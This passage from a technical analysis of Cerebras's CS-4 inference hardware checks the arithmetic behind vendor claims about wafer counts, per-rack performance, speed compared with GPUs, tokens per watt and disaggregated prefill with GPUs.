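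The linear-attention layers limit the number of requests much less. According to SGLang, their summaries take up about 54 MB per request on each GPU. If that is for the usual arrangement of eight GPUs, each layer needs about 6.3 MB per request, and a wafer with two such layers and 12 GB of free memory has room for more than 900 requests, so Chieng can reasonably leave these layers out of the calculation. But all of these figures are upper limits, since the cores also need some SRAM for their programs and working data.

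The limit applies only to requests for which the model is currently generating text. When a conversation pauses, the operator can move its cache to cheaper memory elsewhere and bring it back later. At 0.3 TB/s, each dense-layer wafer would need about 0.5 milliseconds to load its 151 MB of the cache, and all 24 could load at the same time. Caches also arrive over the network when GPUs do the prefill. *Cerebras launches disaggregated inference* (Talpade, 2026) reports that Cerebras has this arrangement in production. These transfers compete with the activations for the same links. Xie and colleagues calculated a transfer time of several milliseconds for the CS-3's slower links and warned that such delays make it harder to keep the wafers busy.

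Cerebras does not consider the number of simultaneous requests a good way to compare systems. It prefers total tokens per second per megawatt at equal speed per user (Owen, 2026, *How Cerebras runs a 3T-parameter model on 44 GB chips*). That is a sensible basis for choosing between products, but an operator still has to know the limit on simultaneous requests, because the 186th long request has to wait or go to another set of 20 racks.

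#### A second estimate: DeepSeek V4 Pro

Xie, Shan and Chu made a similar calculation for DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open model with 1.6 trillion weights. They estimate that it needs at least 20 systems with a context of one million tokens, and about 40 to serve 256 requests at once. They estimate that the larger installation would cost more than $20 million and draw 1 MW.

"Systems" here must refer to single wafers, as in the CS-3. At four bits per weight, the model occupies 0.8 TB, which fills just over 18 wafers. Forty wafers at 25 kW each draw 1 MW. In CS-4s, 40 wafers would occupy 14 racks and draw about 1.8 MW.

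| | Kimi K3 (Chieng) | DeepSeek V4 Pro (Xie, Shan and Chu) |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | 3 trillion | 1.6 trillion |
| Wafers for the weights alone | 35 | 19 |
| Wafers with room for many requests | 59 | about 40 |
| Requests at once | about 185 | 256 |
| CS-4 racks | 20 | 14 |

The manufacturer's estimate and the outside analysts' estimate fit together well. In both, a usable installation needs roughly twice as many wafers as the weights alone would. In the DeepSeek estimate, going from 20 wafers to 40 adds 880 GB of memory for 256 requests, or 3.4 GB each. That is close to the 3.6 GB that a 256k-token request on Kimi K3 takes up across the model's 24 dense layers.

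### Models with 10 trillion and 50 trillion weights

The CS-4's promised 1,000 tokens per second on models with more than 10 trillion weights is an extrapolation from internal benchmarks. For the same speed beyond 50 trillion weights, which it promises on the product page, Cerebras cites no source. (Techzine's *Cerebras launches CS-4 for faster AI inference* has 50 quadrillion, evidently a slip.)

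The best public measurement to start from is for a much smaller model. In May 2026, Cerebras ran the one-trillion-weight Kimi K2.6 at 981 tokens per second, according to VentureBeat's *Cerebras says its chips run a trillion-parameter AI model*. Kimi K2.6 was the first open model of that size that Cerebras had served in production. This was before the CS-4, so the model presumably ran on the CS-3.

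At 981 tokens per second, each token takes about 1,020 µs. The weights need at least 12 wafers, and 12 hops at 5 µs each take only 60 µs, so nearly all the time goes to computation. If doubling the clock speed halves the computation time, Kimi K2.6 would need about 480 µs of computation per token on the CS-4 and run at close to 2,000 tokens per second.

The links matter more for larger models. The table below assumes four bits per weight and 2 µs per hop. The low end of each range covers only the weights, packed without gaps, and the high end assumes the same number of wafers per terabyte as Chieng's example.

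| Weights | Memory for weights | Wafers | CS-4 racks | Power | Link delay per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 trillion | 1.5 TB | 35–59 | 12–20 | 1.5–2.7 MW | 70–118 µs |
| 10 trillion | 5 TB | 114–197 | 38–66 | 4.8–8.9 MW | 228–394 µs |
| 50 trillion | 25 TB | 569–984 | 190–328 | 24–44 MW | 1,138–1,968 µs |

Meeting the claim for a model with 10 trillion weights is possible but demanding. At 1,000 tokens per second, the links would leave about 610 to 770 µs per token for computing. That is 1.3 to 1.6 times the computing time Kimi K2.6 would need on the same hardware, but the model is ten times as large. It could be enough, because a mixture-of-experts model can grow mainly by adding experts without each token using more of them.

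But adding experts makes each layer larger, and Cerebras's method depends on each layer fitting on one wafer. If a model with 10 trillion weights had 93 layers, like Kimi K3, each layer would take up 54 GB, more than a wafer's 44 GB. Moving the attention part to another wafer would not help much, because the experts contain about 97 percent of Kimi K3's weights. The model would need at least 114 layers for each to fit, and more to leave any room for the cache. Otherwise Cerebras would have to divide a layer's experts among wafers, which Xie, Shan and Chu consider impractical.

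The claim for 50 trillion weights is much harder to accept. A rate of 1,000 tokens per second leaves 1 ms per token, which allows at most 500 hops of 2 µs even if computation took no time. A chain of 500 wafers holds 22 TB, or 44 trillion weights at four bits, so link delay alone would keep a 50-trillion-weight model from reaching that rate.

Cerebras could get around this by producing several tokens per pass. In speculative decoding, a small model drafts the next few tokens, and the large model checks them in one pass and keeps those consistent with its own predictions. For Kimi K3, vLLM reports an average of about 2.6 accepted tokens per pass in creative writing and 4.7 in coding. At 1,000 tokens per second, a pass could then take 2,600 µs in creative writing or 4,700 µs in coding. The time spent on links in a 50-trillion-weight model would fit into either, although it could take up three-quarters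 of a pass in creative writing.

Storing the weights with fewer bits or splitting each layer across wafers would also shorten the chain. A 50-trillion-weight model with 93 layers would need about seven wafers per layer. If every token made one trip to its experts and one trip back in each layer, it would make 186 trips. At 2 µs each, these would take 372 µs, a third or less of the delay in a single long chain. Uneven loads and limited bandwidth would add to that, but at this size splitting layers, which Xie, Shan and Chu rule out, might be faster than the method Cerebras uses.

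Cerebras has not said which of these methods the 50-trillion figure assumes. Its Hot Chips post lists support for such models only as a target for the CS-5. If "support" means only that the model fits, the CS-4 can also support 50 trillion weights, provided the customer has room for at least 190 racks.

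## What the claimed tripling of performance per rack measures

A large model can fill dozens of racks, so it matters to customers how much more a CS-4 rack can do than the rack it replaces. Tom's Hardware credited Nexus with tripling "rack-scale performance" in the headline of its Hot Chips report on 27 August 2026. The headline doesn't specify the older rack used for comparison or the kind of performance that tripled.

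### Where the figure comes from

Cerebras does not seem to have made the claim in writing. Neither its post on the talk nor its product page mentions a threefold gain in performance. ServeTheHome, which covered the talk slide by slide, reports a sixfold improvement "on paper" for most throughput and bandwidth figures, but no threefold one. No known slide or statement from Cerebras gives the baseline for the headline.

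The likeliest baseline is a rack with two CS-3s. ServeTheHome made that comparison at the launch, a week before the talk, and arrived at "around 3x". The calculation uses peak compute, the most arithmetic the processors could do per second:

CS-4 rack: 3 wafers × 250 petaflops = 750 petaflops

CS-3 rack: 2 wafers × 125 petaflops = 250 petaflops

750 ÷ 250 = 3

One backpack therefore has the same peak compute as a CS-3 rack. Memory bandwidth and off-wafer bandwidth per rack also triple, because both doubled on each wafer.

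### Three times or six times

In its press release, Cerebras compares the CS-4 with one CS-3, which takes up only half a rack. Compute rises sixfold, from 125 to 750 petaflops, and the three bandwidth figures in the same table also rise sixfold. Cerebras clearly labels the columns "one wafer" and "3 wafers", but a reader who assumes both systems fill a rack would overestimate the gain per rack by a factor of two. The table omits memory, which only triples in this comparison, and power, which rises 5.4 to 5.9 times.

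Some coverage mixes up the two comparisons. Gear Live reports three times the compute per rack and attributes it to the doubled clock and to three wafers "instead of one", but those two changes together would give six times the compute. The tripling in Futurum's headline refers to the number of wafers in a system.

Even the baseline of two wafers per rack depends on the height of the rack. *World's Largest Chip Gets a New Home*, a Tom's Hardware article on the first Cerebras system, the CS-1, reports that the system is 15 rack units high and that three fit in one rack. *Cerebras Unveils Wafer Scale Engine Two (WSE2)*, an article on the second generation, reports that two systems fit in a standard 42-unit rack and three in a 46-unit rack, if the site can power them all. The CS-3 is 16 units high, so three would need a 48-unit rack.

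| What the CS-4 replaces | Peak compute (sparse FP16) | Gain from more wafers | Gain from the clock | Total gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One CS-3 | 125 petaflops | 3× | 2× | 6× |
| Two CS-3s in a 42-unit rack | 250 petaflops | 1.5× | 2× | 3× |
| Three CS-3s in a 48-unit rack | 375 petaflops | none | 2× | 2× |

The middle row is the fairest general comparison, because two systems per rack is the configuration Cerebras sold as the CS-3 Rack. But the gain per rack equals the gain per square meter only if the old and new racks take up the same floor area. Neither the press release nor the Hot Chips post gives the dimensions of the Nexus rack. If it is deeper or wider than a CS-3 rack, the gain per square meter is less than threefold.

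### How much of the gain comes from Nexus

Relative to two CS-3s, the tripling comes from using 1.5 times as many wafers and doubling the clock speed. The clock speed contributes more, since three wafers at the old speed would provide 375 petaflops, while two at the new speed would provide 500.

Nexus fits more wafers in each rack by removing equipment from around them. The pumps and heat exchangers still take up space elsewhere, so part of the gain in density comes from no longer counting them as part of the rack.

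The doubled clock also depends on Nexus, but the improvements closest to the wafer, such as the shorter path for the current, are in the backpack. Crediting Nexus in the headline is therefore fair if Nexus includes the backpacks, as it does in Cerebras's description. If the name means only the frame and power equipment that a customer keeps when upgrading, Nexus directly accounts for only the factor of 1.5. The frame supplies the electricity for the faster clock, but it could not by itself have doubled the speed of a wafer in the CS-3's housing.

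### Memory and power

Other measures improve much less than peak compute. The table compares a CS-4 with two CS-3s, using 23 kW for each CS-3 and the 125 to 135 kW that Xie, Shan and Chu estimate for the new rack.

| Per rack | Two CS-3s | CS-4 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peak compute, sparse FP16 | 250 petaflops | 750 petaflops | 3 |
| Memory bandwidth | 43.2 PB/s | 129.6 PB/s | 3 |
| Off-wafer bandwidth | 2.4 Tbit/s | 7.2 Tbit/s | 3 |
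| SRAM | 88 GB | 132 GB | 1.5 |
| Power | 46 kW | 125–135 kW | 2.7–2.9 |
| Peak compute per kilowatt | 5.4 petaflops | 5.6–6.0 petaflops | 1.02–1.10 |
| SRAM per kilowatt | 1.9 GB | 1.0–1.1 GB | 0.51–0.55 |

Memory grows only with the number of wafers, which limits how much a customer can reduce the number of racks by moving to the CS-4. In Chieng's example, Kimi K3 needs 59 wafers, or 30 racks of CS-3s. Ten CS-4 racks would match the peak compute of those CS-3 racks, but they would hold only 30 wafers, and the model's weights alone require 35. The customer would need 20 CS-4 racks to hold all 59 wafers.

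For a small model, the memory left for the KV cache can grow by more than the factor of 1.5 by which total memory grows. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b takes up about 60 GB at four bits per weight. That leaves 28 GB for the KV cache in a rack of two CS-3s and 72 GB in a CS-4, about 2.6 times as much.

Peak compute per watt hardly changes, because the rack's power rises almost as fast as its performance. Xie, Shan and Chu describe the improvement as slight at best, and it is 2 to 10 percent by the figures above. That range may be too high, because only the CS-3's power figure includes pumps. At the upper estimate of 135 kW for the new rack, adding 3 kW for pumping would bring the total to 138 kW, three times the old rack's power, and cancel the gain.

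The change in performance per watt also depends on the power estimates. Futurum's range of 120 to 140 kW for the CS-4 gives between a 1 percent loss and a 15 percent gain. The gain would be 20 to 30 percent with ServeTheHome's less well-supported figure of 27 kW per CS-3 and Xie, Shan and Chu's range for the new rack. No combination of these figures gives a gain close to the tenfold increase in throughput per watt that Cerebras claims, so nearly all of that increase would have to come from how the system runs models.

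Cerebras makes its tenfold claim relative to the CS-3, and a rack of two CS-3s draws only about a third as much power as a CS-4. The Next Web's *Cerebras launches the CS-4, its first multi-wafer system* suggests that the claim has a plausible basis because the CS-4 rack draws roughly half as much power as comparable AMD and Nvidia racks, but those racks are not the baseline for the claim.

### From peak compute to delivered tokens

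The 750 petaflops is a sparse figure. A model with few zeros runs at the dense rate, and published figures for that rate disagree. The one-eighth ratio of dense to sparse performance from Xie and colleagues gives about 94 petaflops per rack, while The Next Web's figure of 25 petaflops per wafer, a tenth of the sparse rate, gives 75. A tenth also fits the older WSE-2, which Gwennap rates at 7.5 petaflops and ServeTheHome lists at 75 with sparsity. If the same ratio applies to the WSE-3 and the Turbo, the comparison between the two racks is the same at either rate.

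A more serious limitation is that decode may use very little of the available arithmetic. Kimi K3 uses 104 billion weights per token, and each takes one multiplication and one addition, for a total of 208 billion operations. If 67 users each receive 1,000 tokens per second, as in the earlier example of a full pipeline, the work comes to

67 × 1,000 × 208 billion ≈ 14 petaflops

The 59 wafers that run the model have a dense peak of roughly 1,500 to 1,800 petaflops, so this is less than 1 percent of that peak. The calculation leaves out attention to earlier tokens, which adds a lot of arithmetic in long conversations. Larger groups of requests would also use more of the peak. But in this example, extra arithmetic capacity alone would do little for users.

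Output per rack could still triple, because the memory and the connections also became faster. Xie, Shan and Chu expect the doubled memory bandwidth to nearly double each user's speed, all else being equal. If that speed doubled, 20 CS-4 racks running Kimi K3 would produce twice as many tokens as 30 CS-3 racks, or three times as many per rack.

Anything that does not speed up with the clock reduces this gain. Suppose 10 percent of the time per token stays the same and the rest halves. The new time is 0.10 + 0.45 = 0.55 of the old one, so each wafer is 1.8 times as fast and each rack delivers 2.7 times the performance. Delays between wafers fall by a factor of 2.5 over direct links but only about 1.7 through switches, so the choice of network also affects the gain.

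A CS-4 rack could triple its output even though its memory has room for only about 1.5 times as many requests at once, assuming the weights take up the same share of each wafer. If each request finishes in half the time, it frees its part of the KV cache sooner, and the rack can complete three times as many requests per hour. The gain is smaller for an AI agent that often pauses to run a program or search the web, because its cache may stay in SRAM during pauses that a faster wafer does not shorten.

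Cerebras has not published a measurement that would settle the question. Its figure of more than 4,400 tokens per second on gpt-oss-120b is the speed for one user. Futurum points out that Cerebras does not disclose the number of wafers, batch size, context length or number of simultaneous users for this figure, so nobody can convert it into output per rack. The same model would make a good test because one copy fits in either rack. Cerebras could run it on both with prompts of equal length and report both total tokens per second and speed per user.

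### When a gain per rack is useful

Performance per rack matters most to a buyer who has plenty of power but little floor space. An operator with 100 free rack positions could install 25,000 petaflops of peak compute with CS-3s or 75,000 with CS-4s. For the CS-4s, the site would have to supply 12.5 to 13.5 MW and remove that much heat, compared with 4.6 MW for the CS-3s.

New data centers designed for GPUs may meet this condition. A rack position built for the 240 to 250 kW racks that Futurum expects from AMD and Nvidia would have enough power for a CS-4, while a pair of CS-3s would use less than a fifth of that power. An older building with much less power per rack might have to leave positions empty around each CS-4, which would cancel much of the benefit.

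When power is the limit, the buyer installs fewer racks and gets about the same total performance. The next table assumes 10 MW for the racks alone, component costs of $450,000 per wafer for both generations, and 59 wafers for each copy of Kimi K3.

| With 10 MW | CS-3 | CS-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Racks | 217 | 74–80 |
| Wafers | 434 | 222–240 |
| Peak compute, sparse FP16 | 54,250 petaflops | 55,500–60,000 petaflops |
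| SRAM | 19.1 TB | 9.8–10.6 TB |
| Complete copies of Kimi K3 | 7 | 3–4 |
| Component cost | $195 million | $100–108 million |

If each copy runs twice as fast on the CS-4, three or four copies produce as much as six to eight on the CS-3. The older systems could run seven, so the site's total output would barely change, but each user would get answers twice as fast. Xie, Shan and Chu call the CS-4 a "no-brainer" because customers can get double the token revenue for the same hardware spending. However, those customers also need nearly twice as much power.

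Cerebras's largest customers are likely to care more about power than about rack positions. In its launch post, the company writes that data center operators want "higher throughput per gigawatt", and Xie and colleagues describe its agreement with OpenAI as a 750 MW deal. If all of that power went to the racks, it could run about 16,300 racks of CS-3s or 5,600 to 6,000 CS-4s, and the peak compute of the two options would differ by only 2 to 10 percent.

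## Speed compared with GPUs, and tokens per watt

Cerebras claims that the CS-4 is up to 30 times as fast as GPUs and produces up to ten times as many tokens per watt as the CS-3. The speed claim is for a single user. Tokens per watt is the total output for all users divided by the power draw, and it limits how many tokens an operator can sell from a fixed electricity supply.

Operators can trade speed for throughput. SemiAnalysis' *Running gpt-oss-120b on MI355X* reports that one recent AMD GPU handled 38,497 tokens per second at a speed of 50 tokens per second per user. The GPU was serving about 770 users if all of these tokens were output, or about 86 if the count includes prompts, which made up eight-ninths of the tokens in this test. With fewer users, each would have received a faster answer, but total throughput would have fallen.

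The result of comparing two systems therefore depends on the speed at which they are tested. Xie and colleagues cite results in which Nvidia's GB300 NVL72 rack has 20 times the throughput of H100s at 40 tokens per second per user and 100 times at 120. The advantage grows because an older system can serve very few users near its top speed.

### The claim of 30 times GPU speed

Cerebras reports in its press release that the CS-4 generates more than 4,400 tokens per second per user on gpt-oss-120b, up to 30 times as fast as "GPU solutions" on the same prompts. It adds in a footnote that results vary with the model, context length, numerical precision and serving configuration, but does not give the settings it used.

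Cerebras's launch post attributes the comparison to "Artificial analysis and internal benchmarking". Artificial Analysis is an independent firm that measures the speed of AI services. Cerebras does not separate the firm's numbers from its own. The GPU speeds most likely came from Artificial Analysis and the CS-4 speed from Cerebras, since ServeTheHome reported at the launch that the CS-4 was still in early access. Cerebras nevertheless calls the result a record for inference "available in production".

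If the factor of 30 applies to the 4,400 tokens per second, the GPU system produced about 147. Cerebras has not said which GPUs the system used, how many there were or which company ran them. Its GPU baseline for the same model was faster a year earlier. In August 2025, it announced 3,000 tokens per second on its previous generation and described its service as 16 times as fast as the median GPU cloud, which implies a median of about 190 tokens per second. Clarifai (2025), which hosts AI models, announced a faster figure, saying that Artificial Analysis had measured its version of gpt-oss-120b at 313 tokens per second. If that service ran on GPUs, as seems likely, the CS-4 would be 14 times as fast.

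On gpt-oss-120b, the CS-4's 4,400 tokens per second is about 1.5 times the CS-3's 2025 figure of 3,000, short of the claimed maximum of twice the speed. The comparison is rough because the tests may have used different prompts or software.

Futurum objects that Cerebras chose the GPU systems in the comparison and that details of the CS-4's configuration are missing, such as the wafer count, batch size and context length. The wafer count matters because spreading a model over more wafers gives each layer more cores. Futurum adds that a speed record on a model of this size reveals little about the cost of serving models with trillions of weights, but it accepts that no other shipping system comes close to 4,400 tokens per second per user.

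Xie, Shan and Chu find the claim of a 30-fold speed advantage over GPUs plausible even for the largest models. They forecast nearly 4,000 tokens per second for the CS-4. For Nvidia's Blackwell GPUs, they expect a theoretical maximum of 200 and a more realistic 100 with a reasonable number of users. The CS-4 would therefore be 20 to 40 times as fast.

However, the same forecast's figure for the CS-3 is 2,000 tokens per second, much higher than the published results. Kimi K2.6 ran at 981 tokens per second and GPT-5.6 Sol at 750, both before the CS-4 launch. If the CS-4 doubled those speeds, it would reach about 1,500 to 2,000, or roughly 7 to 20 times the analysts' figures for Blackwell. A factor of 30 is believable as a best case, but a lower factor is better supported for the largest models.

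GPUs are also getting faster. A Rubin GPU has nearly three times the memory bandwidth of a Blackwell GPU. Xie, Shan and Chu also discuss TileRT, software intended to raise the speed per user on Nvidia hardware. They expect such software to get close to the limit set by HBM but not to match a system that runs entirely from SRAM.

No independent tester appears to have published a CS-4 result by early December 2026. Artificial Analysis could resolve much of the uncertainty by testing a CS-4 service once customers can use one, but an outside speed test would not reveal how many wafers were running the model.

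### Why 2,000 times the bandwidth gives far less speed

A WSE-3 Turbo reads its memory at 43,200 TB/s, almost 2,000 times as fast as a Rubin GPU, which reads at about 22 TB/s. Cerebras uses this ratio in its marketing but claims only a 30-fold gain in speed.

gpt-oss-120b illustrates the gap. It uses about 5.1 billion of its weights for each token, and these take up roughly 5 GB in the format OpenAI released, which keeps some of them at 16 bits. The table shows how long each processor would take to read them, ignoring all other delays.

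| | Memory bandwidth | Time to read 5 GB | Limit for one user |
|---|---|---|---|
| B200 GPU | 8 TB/s | 625 µs | 1,600 tokens/s |
| Rubin GPU | 22 TB/s | 227 µs | 4,400 tokens/s |
| WSE-3 Turbo | 43,200 TB/s | 0.12 µs | 8.6 million tokens/s |

At its reported speed of 4,400 tokens per second, the CS-4 takes 227 µs per token, and reading the weights takes about 0.05% of that time. That speed happens to equal the bandwidth limit for a single Rubin GPU, so bandwidth alone would not prevent the GPU from matching it.

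The wafer spends most of the time per token on work other than reading weights. The model has 36 layers, which leaves about 6 µs for each. Within a layer, many cores calculate parts of a result, and the wafer has to combine those parts before the next step can begin. More bandwidth does not shorten this wait. If a message advances one core per clock cycle, it takes 0.34 µs to cross the wafer, which is roughly 950 cores wide. That is almost three times as long as reading all the weights for the token.

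GPUs also fall well short of their limits, partly because operators share each one among many users. Each layer of gpt-oss-120b has 128 experts, and each token uses four. If 64 users share a GPU and their tokens select experts at random, the tokens together use about 87 percent of the experts, so the GPU reads about 56 GB per pass instead of 5 GB. A B200 could then give each user at most 143 tokens per second, although its total output would rise from 1,600 to about 9,100 tokens per second.

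The 143 is very close to the 147 that Cerebras's claim implies. The GPU in the comparison may have been serving 64 people, though the match doesn't prove it. Artificial Analysis tests public services, which normally share their hardware among users. The load can differ even when the prompts are identical, so the factor of 30 may partly reflect how many users each operator chose to serve at once.

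Communication between GPUs also slows them down. In its Hot Chips post, Cerebras argues that with few users, this communication can take as long as the computation. Splitting a model across eight GPUs provides eight times the bandwidth of one but requires more communication.

Cerebras makes a more modest speed claim in Talpade's November post on disaggregated inference. An illustration there shows a tenfold gain in decode speed, while Talpade writes that the wafer has 5,400 times the memory bandwidth of a GB300 GPU.

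### A CS-4 rack and a Vera Rubin rack

A single wafer and a single GPU differ greatly in size and price, so comparing whole racks is more useful. The table compares a CS-4 with Nvidia's Vera Rubin NVL72, which has 72 GPUs. The NVL72's memory figures are 72 times the 288 GB and 22 TB/s of one Rubin GPU.

| Per rack | CS-4 | Vera Rubin NVL72 |
|---|---|---|
| Processors | 3 wafers | 72 GPUs |
| Main memory for the model | 132 GB SRAM | 20.7 TB HBM |
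| Bandwidth of that memory | 129.6 PB/s | about 1.6 PB/s |
| Links between processors | 0.9 TB/s | 260 TB/s |
| Dense compute | 75–94 petaflops (16-bit) | about 2,500 petaflops (4-bit) |
| Power | 125–135 kW | 240–250 kW (Futurum) |

The CS-4 has about 80 times the memory bandwidth of the NVL72 at half the power, but the NVL72 has about 157 times the memory. The NVL72 also has a large lead in compute, though the compute figures are for different precisions, which exaggerates the gap.

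Kimi K3's weights take up 1.5 TB, so one NVL72 can hold them and still have about 19 TB free for users' conversations, enough for close to 5,000 at 256k tokens each. In Chieng's layout, the same model needs 20 CS-4 racks, which have room for about 185 such conversations, but each user could receive 1,000 to 2,000 tokens per second.

This makes it hard for the CS-4 to compete on tokens per watt when users accept slower answers. If all 185 users received 1,000 tokens per second, the 20 racks would produce 185,000 tokens per second from about 2.6 MW, or 71 tokens per second per kilowatt. An NVL72 drawing 245 kW would match that efficiency at 17,400 tokens per second, which is only 174 users at 100 tokens per second each, and it has the memory for many more. With shorter conversations, the CS-4 could serve more users and narrow the gap, but its strength is how fast it answers each user.

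#### On-wafer fabric and NVLink

Cerebras also says in its Hot Chips post that one wafer's internal fabric, at 53.5 PB/s, is more than 200 times as fast as NVLink, the 260 TB/s network that connects the 72 GPUs in a Rubin rack.

The arithmetic is correct, but the fabric total is a sum over short connections between neighboring cores, while NVLink carries data between any two GPUs in the rack. The comparison also leaves out the connections inside each GPU.

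But the NVL72 can probably move more traffic across the middle of the system than the wafer can. The earlier rough estimate for the wafer was 14 TB/s. Each GPU's share of the NVL72's 260 TB/s is 3.6 TB/s, or 1.8 TB/s in each direction if the total counts both. Half of the GPUs could then send about 65 TB/s to the other half, nearly five times the estimate for the wafer. For links between separate processors, the NVL72 has nearly 290 times the bandwidth of a CS-4.

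Cerebras has a better argument when it says that it keeps whole layers on one wafer, while GPUs that share a layer have to send the heavy traffic within it over NVLink. Cerebras also points to the roughly 5,000 cables in Nvidia's design, which add cost and can fail. According to Gear Live, chief system architect JP Fricker called them "a mess" in the Hot Chips talk. A large model on Cerebras hardware still needs fiber between dozens of wafers, but far less data has to cross it.

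### How disaggregated inference works

The rack comparison also shows why an operator might want both kinds of machine. For prefill, the NVL72 has about 14 times the CS-4's dense compute per kilowatt. If 16-bit numbers cut the GPUs' rate to a quarter, they would still be well ahead. For decode, the wafer's faster memory gives it the lead. In a disaggregated system, a request passes through four steps:

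1. Scheduling software receives the request and assigns it to a group of prefill processors and a copy of the model on wafers.
2. The prefill processors, such as GPUs, work through the prompt and build its KV cache. They can use open-source programs such as vLLM or SGLang.
3. Cerebras's KV Portal software copies the cache into the wafers' memory over the network, using RDMA.
4. The wafers generate the answer while the GPUs start on another prompt.

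Talpade says a partner can build this by adopting Cerebras's complete software, or by keeping its own scheduler and prefill engine and connecting them to the wafers. Amazon Web Services (AWS), Fireworks AI, Gimlet Labs and General Compute have had early access.

The user sees no output until the fourth step. Suppose prefill and the transfer take 2 seconds and the answer has 1,000 tokens. A GPU that decodes at 100 tokens per second finishes after 12 seconds, and a wafer that decodes at 2,000 finishes after 2.5. Decoding is 20 times as fast, but the whole request is only about five times as fast. GeekRadar warns that a congested network or a busy group of wafers could add further delay. But separate hardware keeps long new prompts from interrupting answers already in progress. GeekRadar cites DistServe, a 2024 study in which separating prefill from decoding helped a service meet its latency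 targets for both the first token and later ones.

An operator can also divide the work within decode, with GPUs holding the KV cache and calculating attention while wafers run the experts. Xie, Shan and Chu report that Cerebras claims to support this arrangement, which would ease the wafers' memory shortage. But data would have to cross the network in both directions at every layer, and Talpade ranks it below the simple split between prefill and decode for speed.

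### The fivefold gain from adding GPUs

Cerebras and its partners have announced fivefold gains from disaggregation several times, using different measures and evidence. In March, Cerebras (2026) said a planned design with Amazon's Trainium chips would deliver five times the "high-speed token capacity in the same hardware footprint". In July, AMD (2026) announced up to five times as many tokens per second per watt with its Helios racks. In November, Talpade reported a fivefold gain in production.

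| Announcement | Prefill and decode hardware | What rises fivefold | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cerebras and AWS, March | Trainium and wafers | Token capacity per hardware footprint | Design goal |
| AMD and Cerebras, July | Helios and wafers | Tokens per second per watt | Modeling with Kimi K2.6 |
| Cerebras, November | AMD Instinct GPUs and CS-3s | Tokens per second per megawatt | Measurement with gpt-oss-120b |

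The AMD and November claims are for gains over Cerebras's earlier approach of running models only on wafers, so they don't mean the combination is five times as efficient as GPUs alone. Some coverage also leaves out "per watt". In SiliconANGLE's *Disaggregated AI inference with Cerebras and AMD* (2026), Cerebras's marketing chief, Julie Choi, describes the gain as five times higher throughput.

The November result is the strongest evidence because Cerebras measured it on live traffic and generation speed did not fall. The company switched on disaggregation for a shared gpt-oss-120b service on 14 November and compared output per megawatt before and after. The published chart covers a little over four hours. The result is the company's own and covers only one model, and Talpade does not specify whether the megawatts include the GPUs.

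A simple model shows how much that matters. Let f be the share of their time that wafers previously spent on prefill, and g the power of the added GPUs as a fraction of the wafers' power. If the wafers now spend all their time on decode, then

gain in output per watt = 1 ÷ [(1 − f)(1 + g)]

A fivefold gain would require the wafers to have spent 80 percent of their time on prefill if the GPUs used no power, or 84 percent if the GPUs drew a quarter as much power as the wafers. Such shares are plausible for services with long prompts and short answers, but services with short prompts and long answers would gain much less. If the GPUs drew as much power as the wafers and Cerebras left that power out of its calculation, the true gain would be 2.5 times instead of five.

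AMD's footnote identifies the equipment more clearly, comparing Helios plus wafers with wafers alone in tokens per second per kilowatt at a similar speed per user. This suggests that the calculation includes the power used by both Helios and the wafers, although AMD does not list the two separately.

### The tenfold gain in tokens per watt

Cerebras makes the tenfold claim for the "CS-4 solution". Its launch post attributes the claim to "internal benchmarking and projections", so at least part of the gain was a forecast. Cerebras repeated the claim on its product page and at Hot Chips, where ServeTheHome reported a tenfold increase in tokens per second per watt.

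Separate prefill hardware most likely explains a large part of the gain, since Xie, Shan and Chu see at best a slight improvement from the new system itself. Cerebras was already promoting a fivefold gain from such hardware with AMD, and it presented disaggregation as a main feature of the CS-4. The word "solution" might refer to the combination, but Cerebras also uses it for the rack alone. The company has not confirmed that the tenfold figure includes GPUs, or said which hardware's power the figure counts.

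Even a fivefold gain from disaggregation leaves a factor of two unexplained, which could come from the speed at which Cerebras made the comparison. The launch post presents the tenfold gain as part of a wider range of possible speeds and throughputs. Near the CS-3's top speed, the CS-3 can serve very few users, while the CS-4 can still serve more. The CS-4's advantage there could be much larger than at a moderate speed, just as the GB300's lead over the H100 grows from 20 to 100 times. "Up to" would then refer to the most favorable point in the range.

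If this explanation is right, the tenfold figure combines the gains from adding GPUs and from buying a CS-4. An operator could get the fivefold gain by adding GPUs to existing CS-3s, as Cerebras did in November. The CS-4 would contribute at most another factor of two, and only at some speeds.

Cerebras could resolve this by publishing speed per user, total tokens per second and total power for the CS-3 and the CS-4, each with and without GPUs.

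### A fixed ratio of GPUs to wafers

Xie, Shan and Chu object that a buyer of a disaggregated system fixes the ratio of prefill to decode hardware when ordering it. Workloads change during the five or more years the machines are in use. Reasoning models increased demand for decode because they generate long chains of thought. AI agents then reduced demand for new prefill because they often resend text for which the operator already has a KV cache. Operators with only GPUs can move them between prefill and decode.

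For example, suppose an operator buys enough GPUs and wafers to handle ten new input tokens per output token. If caching reduces the input to five, half of the GPUs are idle. If prompts double in length instead, the GPUs become the bottleneck and half of the wafers are idle.

The agreement that Cerebras and Nvidia announced on 1 December 2026 partly addresses this. In its press release, Nvidia says operators can move its GPUs between prompt processing and other workloads as demand changes. GPUs with no prompts to process could then run a different model, and an operator with GPUs elsewhere in the cluster could assign more of them to long prompts.

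This does not help when answers get longer and the operator runs out of wafers. GPUs can also decode, but not at the speed the customer is paying for. Surplus wafers are also less flexible, although they can do their own prefill. IEEE ComSoc's *AWS to deploy AI inference chips from Cerebras in its data centers* reports that AWS will offer systems with and without separate prefill hardware. It describes the separate version as ideal for "large, stable workloads", which suggests that this version is less suited to workloads that change.

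A mixed system is also harder to operate. Nancy Zheng, a Cerebras vice president, acknowledges in the description of the QCon San Francisco talk *Inside the Disaggregated Architecture Serving LLM Inference* (2026) that the higher throughput turns inference into a distributed systems problem. Futurum asks who would be responsible when a cluster with Cerebras wafers, another company's prefill processors and Arista switches suddenly slows down.

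The Nvidia partnership begins with older equipment. GB300 NVL72 racks handle the prompts, CS-3s generate the tokens and Nvidia's Dynamo software schedules the work (Peddie, 2026, *Cerebras and Nvidia split the inference job*). Customers have started to deploy the combination, and the companies plan to offer it in Cerebras's cloud before the end of 2026. The CS-4, the CS-5 and Vera Rubin are on the roadmap for 2027. Nvidia promises more throughput per megawatt but, as GeekRadar notes, gives no figure comparable to the fivefold one for the AMD system.

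### Nvidia's Groq 3 LPX

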